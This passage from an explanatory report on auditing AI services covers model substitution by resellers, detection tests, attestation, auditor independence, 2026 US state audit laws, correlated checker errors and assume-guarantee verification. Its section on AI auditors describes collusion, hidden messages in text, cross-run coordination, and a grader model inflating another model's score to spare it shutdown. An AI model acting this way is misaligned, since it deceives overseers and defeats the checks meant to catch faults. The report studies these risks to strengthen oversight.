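| AAL-4, continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

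Brundage and colleagues think only the first two levels are feasible in the near term. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers among them. They assumed that large investments would begin soon when they estimated dates for the upper two levels, and they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

The levels apply to whole companies, and no insurer would spend a million dollars auditing a document reader. But the insurer could use an audit of its model's developer as background to a cheaper audit of its own service. It should check the level of the developer's audit, because auditors at AAL-2 and above verify that the model they examined is the one the developer has deployed, but AAL-1 auditors don't. An AAL-1 report could therefore accurately describe a model that the insurer's payment agent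 doesn't use.

### How the service in use can differ

The insurer makes some changes itself. It may reword the agent's prompt or give the agent a tool for sending emails, and these changes leave a trace in the insurer's records. Brundage and colleagues list less obvious changes, such as a relaxed filter or a rule that sends some users' requests to a different model at busy times.

Other changes come from the model's supplier, and the insurer may never hear of them. The supplier may update the model without changing its name, or save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. It may also give the auditor special treatment by recognising well-known test questions and sending them to the genuine model, and everything else to the cheaper one.

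*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that if a company knows what an auditor will accept and has any usable model that meets those criteria, it can always pass by showing the auditor that model. An auditor should therefore keep some expectations private. Checking some answers against a source the company can't adjust also helps. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the chance of catching altered answers depends on how many the provider altered and how many the auditor can check. Suppose the fraud scorer's vendor improves 30 of the 3,000 scores it gives the auditor. If the auditor compares 100 of them, picked at random, with the scores the vendor gave the same claims in live use, the chance of finding at least one altered score is 64%, rising to 96% if the auditor compares 300.

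### Detecting a substituted model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer who sees only a model's answers could tell if the provider had substituted another model. In earlier work, trained classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed copies of themselves, which store each weight less precisely and cost less to run, the same kind of classifier was right only 49% to 52% of the time. Asking a model its name doesn't work either, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different name.

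Another method, model equality testing, compares two sets of answers statistically. When the provider substituted only 20% of answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its intended false alarm rate. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are a better signal, but many providers don't reveal them, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 companies that unofficially resell access to other developers' models and whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like those of a different model than those of the one advertised. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers.

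Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on six services they set up themselves, three of them honest. The fingerprinting method behind the 11 cases wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false flag, so chance can't explain 11, though a hidden prompt or changed settings might explain some of them. One of the likely substitutes scored within two points of the advertised GPT-4o-mini on science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics, so an ordinary benchmark could have missed it.

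Later tests are more accurate. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, however, the formula for clean runs allows a false-alarm rate of up to 17%.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have a very cheap test. It asks a model to choose a letter, number or colour at random. Models are bad at this and each has its own favourites. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored record from the genuine model. For each question j, a standard chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model is the same. The test then combines the five:

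$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent grows without bound as p_j approaches zero, so a single question with a very small p-value can make the combined result significant. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

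An audit costs less than $0.05, and for four advertised models the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. But only one in 16 of those cases was honest, so the test could still have raised false alarms in up to 8% of honest cases. It also rejected GPT-6 Sol every time Miao and colleagues gave it a persona or made other large changes to its instructions, even though the model was the same. That is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which model is running, but an auditor also needs to know if the prompt has changed.

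### When only some answers come from a substitute

Replacing only some of the answers with a cheaper model's saves less money but is much harder to detect. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed real answers from official and cheaper models and counted how often their test flagged the mixture. The test uses questions that the cheaper models tend to get wrong.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
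|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A reseller could therefore replace a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of its cheaper relative and almost always pass. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose questions that were good at detecting these particular substitutes.

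Honest providers vary their settings too, and a test that tolerates this becomes less sensitive. To account for this, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers, and counts those that still stand out. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest services. When 10% of answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it. Even when 25% of answers came from that older release, the detection rate was only 7%. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models.

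Wu and colleagues then tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven gained or lost a flag. They didn't run the same comparison on the official services, so it's unclear how many of those changes were noise, but a single pass is still weak evidence that a reseller would pass the following month.

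Some of their other findings matter more for an agent that moves money. In the first round, four resellers returned requests to use a tool although the researchers had disabled tools, but none did in the second. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (pieces of text) than the official service for identical requests, which could mean hidden instructions or inflated counts. The insurer should enforce the payment agent's permissions in its own software, whatever the model's supplier promises.

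### Proving which model is running

A supplier that wants customers to trust it can offer attestation, which is technical evidence that a machine is running a particular piece of software. The software runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, which is a short code that changes if the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key designed so that nobody can extract it.

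*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to tie an audit to the service in use. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When customers use the service, the enclave checks the model's hash and stops if it doesn't match. It signs each answer together with the audit result, which proves that the answer came from the tested weights.

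In the prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. When Cai and colleagues ran a small model in a GPU's secure mode, throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with one. The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An audit of the compressed version therefore shouldn't count as an audit of the original.

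Customers still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken enclaves. The signature also covers only what the enclave measured. If the payment agent's prompt and tools are outside the enclave, the insurer or supplier can change them without affecting the hash. Suppliers must also agree to offer all this. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial involving Anthropic and AISI, but it covered only small systems that were not in production.

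A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of sealed copy that it can't alter. With each answer, the supplier sends a proof that those weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. The customer still has to trust the cryptography and check that the commitment matches the audited model.

The obstacle is computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or two months for a 2,000-token answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model that size and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds for both, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes and reveals only the values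 along a path through the network, which makes it closer to a spot check. That trade-off seems reasonable for a £1,900 payment, if a supplier would offer it.

Neither technique shows that the model is any good. A model with a backdoor has a valid hash as well.

### Which changes should void the payment agent's audit

When an insurer changes its AI service, it makes more sense to check which audit findings the change affects than to repeat the whole audit. Those findings might include a failure rate for motor claims, a red-team report and a proof that no payment exceeds £5,000. Strictly, every change calls for a new audit, but an insurer that repeated the whole audit for every reworded sentence would soon stop improving its prompts or stop reporting the changes.

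| Change | Findings it voids | Findings that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates, compresses or replaces the model | Failure rate, red-team report | Proof of the £5,000 rule |
| The insurer rewrites the prompt | Failure rate, red-team report | Proof of the £5,000 rule |
| The insurer lets the agent send emails | Red-team report, and probably the failure rate | Proof of the £5,000 rule |
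| The insurer raises the limit to £20,000 | Proof of the rule, red-team report | Failure rate on smaller claims |
| The insurer adds home insurance | Nothing about motor claims, but no finding covers the new ones | All results for motor claims, if the prompt stays the same |
| The insurer changes how it stores old logs | None, if the agent never reads them | All |

Adding an email tool can change the failure rate because the model has to read the tool's description, which may change how it handles ordinary claims. Raising the payout limit to £20,000 means the red-team findings may no longer hold, because a garage will put more work into stealing that much than a smaller sum. If the insurer replaces the policy checker, the agent's results still hold as long as its inputs meet the same specification, but someone has to audit the connection between the checker and the agent again.

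A retest costs less than the first audit because the insurer already has the old attacks and the right answers for the old claims. Rerunning those attacks and claims with a few new ones may be enough if the only change is a reworded sentence, but a new model needs a fresh round of red-teaming.

Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to name the model version and configuration it depends on, and to lapse when either changes materially. They admit there is no consensus yet on what counts as material.

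### Expiry, review and monitoring

A fixed expiry date is simple and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. But if the certificate lasts a year, the agent handles 200 claims a day, and the supplier silently replaces the model on a random day, the unaudited model will handle about 36,500 claims on average before the next audit. A shorter period reduces this number but raises the cost of auditing, even for services that haven't changed.

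Event-triggered review focuses effort on what has changed. It works well for the insurer's own changes, because the insurer's software can block a new prompt or tool until someone has approved a retest. It misses changes that the supplier doesn't announce.

Continuous monitoring can catch some of those. The insurer could run the random-choice test on the model every day for less than $18 a year. At the usual threshold, this would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each alarm would reduce that to about one, if the errors were independent. But a supplier that recognises the questions can evade the test, so the insurer should also watch the agent's real work. If a claims handler checks 50 randomly chosen claims a day and the failure rate rises to 1%, the handler has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within six days.

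Brundage and colleagues recommend all three, matched to how fast things change: a full assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, a review after each new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the service's behaviour and settings. An alarm about the payment agent should also have an immediate effect, such as sending every payment to a claims handler for approval until the insurer knows what has changed.

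## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access to the right version of a service can still reach the wrong conclusion. An unfavourable report might cost the auditor money, or the auditor might make the same mistakes as the service. Independence of interest means the auditor gains nothing from the result, and independence of error means the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to those of the service and of other auditors.

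An auditor can have no interest in the result but still miss the system's mistakes, or can catch the mistakes but have an interest in the result. A university lab that has never taken money from the vendor of the insurer's document reader has no interest in the result. But if the lab grades the reader with the same model the reader runs on, it will probably accept many of the reader's mistakes. Claims handlers employed by the vendor would catch more of those mistakes, but their employer wants to sell document readers.

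### Who chooses, pays and can silence the auditor

A vendor that hires its own auditor can influence the result without bribing anyone. It can ask several firms how they would test its AI service and hire the one with the easiest test. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the vendor can give next year's contract to another firm if the report is harsh. It can also require a confidentiality agreement and then decide what customers get to read.

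Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressures at the companies that build the leading models. Developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily and negotiate the terms privately, and the public sometimes never learns who the evaluator was. An evaluator that publishes a damaging finding may not get access to the next model. The remedies in *Frontier AI Auditing* mostly come from financial auditing:

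| Pressure on the auditor | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The company shops around for a lenient auditor | Standard contract terms that set minimum access and reporting duties |
| The auditor wants to be hired again | Less dependence on any one client, and new ways of paying for audits |
| The auditor owns shares in the company or hopes for a job there | No direct shareholding for lead auditors, public registers of interests, cooling-off periods between jobs |
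| The company controls what others can read | The auditor confirms that the public summary is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions |
| Nobody checks the auditor | An oversight body that can withdraw accreditation, like the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal |

Some of these are hard to apply in such a small field. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that divides its work evenly needs at least seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Many experts also own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one, so the proposal lets recent employees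 work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

How to pay auditors is the least settled part of making them independent. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result still hopes for repeat business. The alternatives include a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by AI developers' insurers, which lose money if an audit misses something. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work and don't recommend one, though they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but many of the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations.

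If the motor insurer chooses and pays the auditor itself, the auditor is independent of the vendor but not of the insurer. If the policy checker rejects some valid claims, the insurer saves money, and the drivers who lose out have no say in who does the audit. A regulator or a motorists' association would have more reason to look for that fault.

### What the 2026 laws require

Three US states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but only Illinois made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but neither required a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

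The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same main audit terms for the signed law. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. A named lead auditor signs the report, and the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

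The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, but the company writes it. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass by following it.

The law also places the duty on developers, not on individual services. It defines catastrophic risk as contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An insurer's payment agent that overpays one garage by £2,000 at a time is far below that threshold. The agent's model could come from a developer with a perfect audit record even if nobody had tested the agent's prompt, tools or access to the bank.

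The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. It is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at the second of their four assurance levels. Bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

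California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary red-team test of a document reader would probably fall outside this rule.

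| Rule on independence | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays its auditor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fee depends on the result | Banned | Banned for state-designated organisations |
| Financial interest | Banned in both directions | Banned if it could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditor reviews its own earlier work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Auditor's staff recently worked for the company | No specific rule | 12-month ban if they had a major role in the subject of the audit |
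| Auditor's staff seek a job with the company | No specific rule | Banned during the audit |
| Limit on income from one client | None | None |

Illinois auditors must disclose conflicts of interest in their reports. In California, licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of those for registered auditors. Neither state's rules change who picks or pays the auditor.

California legislators dropped provisions from earlier drafts of both bills. One version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends. One version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer with certified AI had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for an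 easy certifier. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive, which weakens both incentives.

Virginia only commissioned a study. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), told the commission to consider whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible and, if it recommended one, whether the state could license them. The report was due by November 1. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provided $25,000 for the study, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of one basic audit of a frontier developer. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027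 if all goes well.

### A profession that hardly exists

The most common objection to compulsory audits is that there are too few people to do them. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, an opinion column, complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", with no licence, registry or board to discipline bad auditors. According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called an early version of the bill premature, arguing that standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist.

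Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. This shortage also makes independence harder, because in a field this small most auditors will have worked with, or hope to work for, someone they audit.

Still, few people will train as auditors before there is demand for audits. Illinois gave companies and auditors about 18 months' notice, and only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit. Brundage and colleagues think that accounting, law and security-testing firms could help, and that broad coverage is likely achievable at the lower levels of assurance. Illinois developers may have to choose auditors without California's criteria or registry, because the first Illinois audits begin in the month the criteria are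 due and a year before the registry has to open.

A weak audit can also be worse than none if people rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change much of what employers did.

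### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An auditor also depends on what a company's employees are willing to say. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents came to hack Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

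OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not elaborate. Korbak wrote that the company gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason, though talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

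These accounts don't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and someone can break a sensible rule while doing useful work. In OpenAI's favour, it invited an outside investigator, which published its findings. But the three researchers fear that what OpenAI said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed will probably tell the next auditor less.

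An audit contract could reduce this problem by stating which employees may talk to the auditor, what they may share, and who decides in doubtful cases. AB 1405's whistleblower protection covers people who work for the auditor, so employees of the audited company have to rely on other laws.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Independence of interest does nothing to prevent shared mistakes. The classic evidence is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cited against relying on several versions of a program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

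Of the 27 programs, six never failed on a million test inputs, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Different students had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem. They had nothing to gain from these mistakes, so rules on conflicts of interest would not have helped.

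The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose two checkers examine the document reader's work, and each misses a share q of its faults. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

If each checker misses 10% of faults (q = 10%) and their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 55 out of 1,000 wrong totals instead of 10. The second checker then misses 55% of the faults that the first one misses.

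A weaker second checker can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table compares second checkers that the insurer could add to one that misses 10% of faults.

| Second checker's own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 0 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |

Even an independent checker that misses half of all faults does slightly better than a similar one that misses only a tenth. For the document reader, this could be a few lines of ordinary code that add up the items on the invoice and compare the sum with the total. Such code is useless on an invoice with no itemised list, but its failures have little to do with those of a language model. (A weak checker may also raise more false alarms, which the table ignores.)

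Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose the faults fall into two equal groups, and each checker misses 10% of each group. In one group the checkers all miss the same faults, and in the other they miss faults independently, which gives the correlation of 0.5. A third checker then lowers the share of faults that all of them miss only from 5.5% to 5.05%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%.

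When two checkers tend to miss the same faults, auditors can also underestimate how many remain. Auditors sometimes estimate this number from the overlap between the two checkers' findings. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each checker finds 900. If 810 of those are the same, the usual estimate of the total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. The checkers have found 990 between them, so about ten remain. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have 855 findings in common, and the formula would give a total of 947. They would have found 945 between them, so the auditor would conclude that two faults remain, when 55 do.

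The insurer can measure the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting known errors. If each checker misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors, and 40 of those are the same, the correlation is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since two checkers may miss different crude errors but the same subtle ones.

### AI systems as auditors

AI services are attractive as checkers because a claims handler would need about 100 hours to work out the right answers for 3,000 test claims. But models make similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

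*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

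An insurer that runs two document readers and checks only the claims on which they disagree will miss an error when both readers make the same one. If both return £2,100 for an invoice of £2,400, the insurer won't check that claim. The result also suggests that buying the best model from each of two developers may provide less independence than it seems to.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. The tests for Claude Mythos Preview's system card found very little bias in that model, but they measured only favouritism towards work it believed Claude had written. A judge without that favouritism can still accept a wrong answer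 because it would have made the same mistake.

AI auditors can still be useful. An AI judge could grade all 3,000 test claims, while a claims handler checks the claims the judge rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. If the handler finds no mistakes in 300 accepted claims, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of accepted claims that are wrong. Checking those 300 claims takes about ten hours. The handler shouldn't see the judge's answer first, because someone who has just seen an answer of £2,100 is more likely to read the figure on the invoice as £2,100.

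### Would AI auditors collude?

Two systems collude when they act together to hide something, which goes beyond making the same mistakes. In section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people can readily avoid collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems. It gets harder, he says, as the systems become more diverse in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. Hiding a fault requires every system that could reveal it to keep quiet and to expect the others to do the same. The people in charge can make that difficult by giving the systems different information, preventing them from communicating and rewarding any that expose a deception.

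Suppose the insurer asks several AI services whether a new payment agent is safe, and each has a 90% chance of going along with a cover-up. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 59% for five services and 35% for ten. If all ten run on one model and reach the same decision, that chance is still 90%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on the services being diverse, as does the calculation for two checkers.

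AI systems are less diverse than Drexler expected, and people have less control over how they communicate. In AISI's July tests, agents used public messages to coordinate between runs that AISI had counted as separate, though they weren't trying to deceive an auditor. Other researchers have shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that models playing rival sellers can keep prices high without being told to cooperate. Many of these experiments used copies of one model, where Drexler would also expect trouble.

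Drexler's point that conspirators can't rely on each other doesn't apply when one evaluator is lenient on its own. In some simulations where one model graded another, the grader raised the other model's score after learning that a low score would get that model shut down, although nobody had told the grader to protect it. Researchers designed these situations to encourage this behavior, so they don't show how often it would happen in a real audit.

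An objection from one system also helps only if someone believes it. If nine services approve the payment agent and one objects, a busy manager may dismiss the objection as an error. The manager is more likely to believe an objection that a person can check, for example because the service cites a particular claim and the amount on the invoice. An insurer that uses AI auditors should therefore require evidence with every objection and have a person review it, however many of the other services disagree. To detect auditors that stay silent about problems, the insurer can plant a few known faults in each audit and drop any auditor that repeatedly fails to report them.

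## When guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole

The insurer can't tell from four good audit reports whether its claims system will ever pay more than a driver's policy allows, because each report covers only one service. To answer such questions, engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule: if one part ensures a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system ensures A, then the whole system ensures P.

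Suppose the payment agent never pays more than the limit it receives from the policy checker. Then no payment exceeds what the policy allows, as long as that limit is right. If the policy checker ensures that the limit is right, the two services together ensure that no payment exceeds what the policy allows. For the £2,400 invoice with a £500 excess, the right limit is £1,900, so the driver gets at most £1,900.

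The policy checker, though, also assumes that the document reader's fields are right. If the reader returns £4,400 for that invoice, the checker can't work out the right limit. The rule therefore shows only that payments stay within the policy when this assumption holds. The auditor has measured the reader's failure rate but hasn't proved it to be zero, so the conclusion about the whole system can't be certain either.

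### The algebra of contracts

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) sets out the standard formal version. A behaviour is a complete record of one run, which for the insurer means everything that happens to one claim. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and G is the set of behaviours the contract permits. By convention, G includes every behaviour outside A, because a service isn't at fault when its assumption fails.

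One contract refines another if a service that meets the first can safely replace a service that meets the second:

$$(A_1,G_1)\preceq(A_2,G_2)\quad\text{when}\quad A_1\supseteq A_2\ \text{ and }\ G_1\subseteq G_2$$

A replacement service has to work in every situation where the old one did, and it can't do anything the old contract ruled out. If the old payment agent could handle several claims at once, a new agent that works only when claims arrive one at a time fails the first condition, however carefully it handles money.

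When two services work together, their joint contract is

$$G=G_1\cap G_2,\qquad A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup\neg(G_1\cap G_2)$$

where ¬ means all behaviours outside the set. The guarantee is simple, since both services must keep their own. The assumption looks odd because it is larger than the overlap of the two original assumptions. Suppose the reader's fields are right but the policy checker's limit is wrong. This behaviour breaks the payment agent's assumption, so one might expect the insurer to have to rule it out separately. But the policy checker's guarantee already rules it out, so the formula adds it to A as a case nobody needs to worry about. The joint assumption then covers every claim with correct fields, and the insurer doesn't have to assume anything about the limit.

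### Assumptions that go round in a circle

The rule fails if each service relies on the other for the same thing. Suppose the policy checker guarantees correct total payments, assuming the payment agent refuses duplicate claims. The payment agent guarantees to refuse duplicates, assuming the policy checker never approves one. A driver submits the claim for the dented door twice, the policy checker approves both claims, and the agent pays £3,800. Neither service has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false.

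Two services can safely depend on each other if each relies only on what the other did earlier. Suppose a policy has a yearly limit of £6,000. The policy checker limits the next payment to what is left of the £6,000, assuming that earlier payments stayed within the limit. The payment agent keeps the new total within the limit, assuming that the policy checker's latest figure is right. At the start of the year there are no payments, so the checker's assumption holds, and each guarantee then supports the next one. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that circular rules need an inductive argument like this to be sound. The duplicate claim has no such order, because both guarantees concern the same claim at the same moment.

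### Working out what a camera network must get right

Assume-guarantee reasoning is especially useful when one part is too complicated to analyse. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates, from camera images of the taxiway, how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

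Nobody can model every picture that the camera might take in every kind of light. The researchers therefore left out the camera and the network, and analysed only the controller and the aircraft:

$$\frac{\langle A,\ \text{controller and aircraft},\ P\rangle\qquad\langle \text{true},\ \text{camera and network},\ A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\ \text{whole system},\ P\rangle}$$

Each triple lists an assumption, a part, and what the part guarantees if the assumption holds. The last line follows from the two above it. "True" means the part needs no assumption.

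The researchers had software derive A rather than choosing it themselves. In the coarsest version, they divided the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, giving nine possible estimates. They first checked that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is right. Then they allowed any estimate, however wrong, and had the software find every sequence that could take the aircraft outside its limits. The software traced each failure back to the estimate that made it unavoidable. Ruling out those sequences leaves the weakest assumption, the one that forbids as little as possible.

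The resulting requirement allows the network to be wrong about the position if the mistake doesn't change the controller's command. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left. The assumption is also much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. The coarsest model has 99 states and its assumption has seven. A finer model with 92,709 states gave an assumption with 301 states and took 82 seconds to analyse.

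The researchers say it is infeasible to prove that the camera and network meet the assumption, so they turned the assumption into a monitor that checks the estimates and aborts if one violates it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With correct estimates, the aircraft stays within its limits | Proved for the simplified model |
| With any estimates that meet the assumption, it stays within its limits | Proved for the simplified model |
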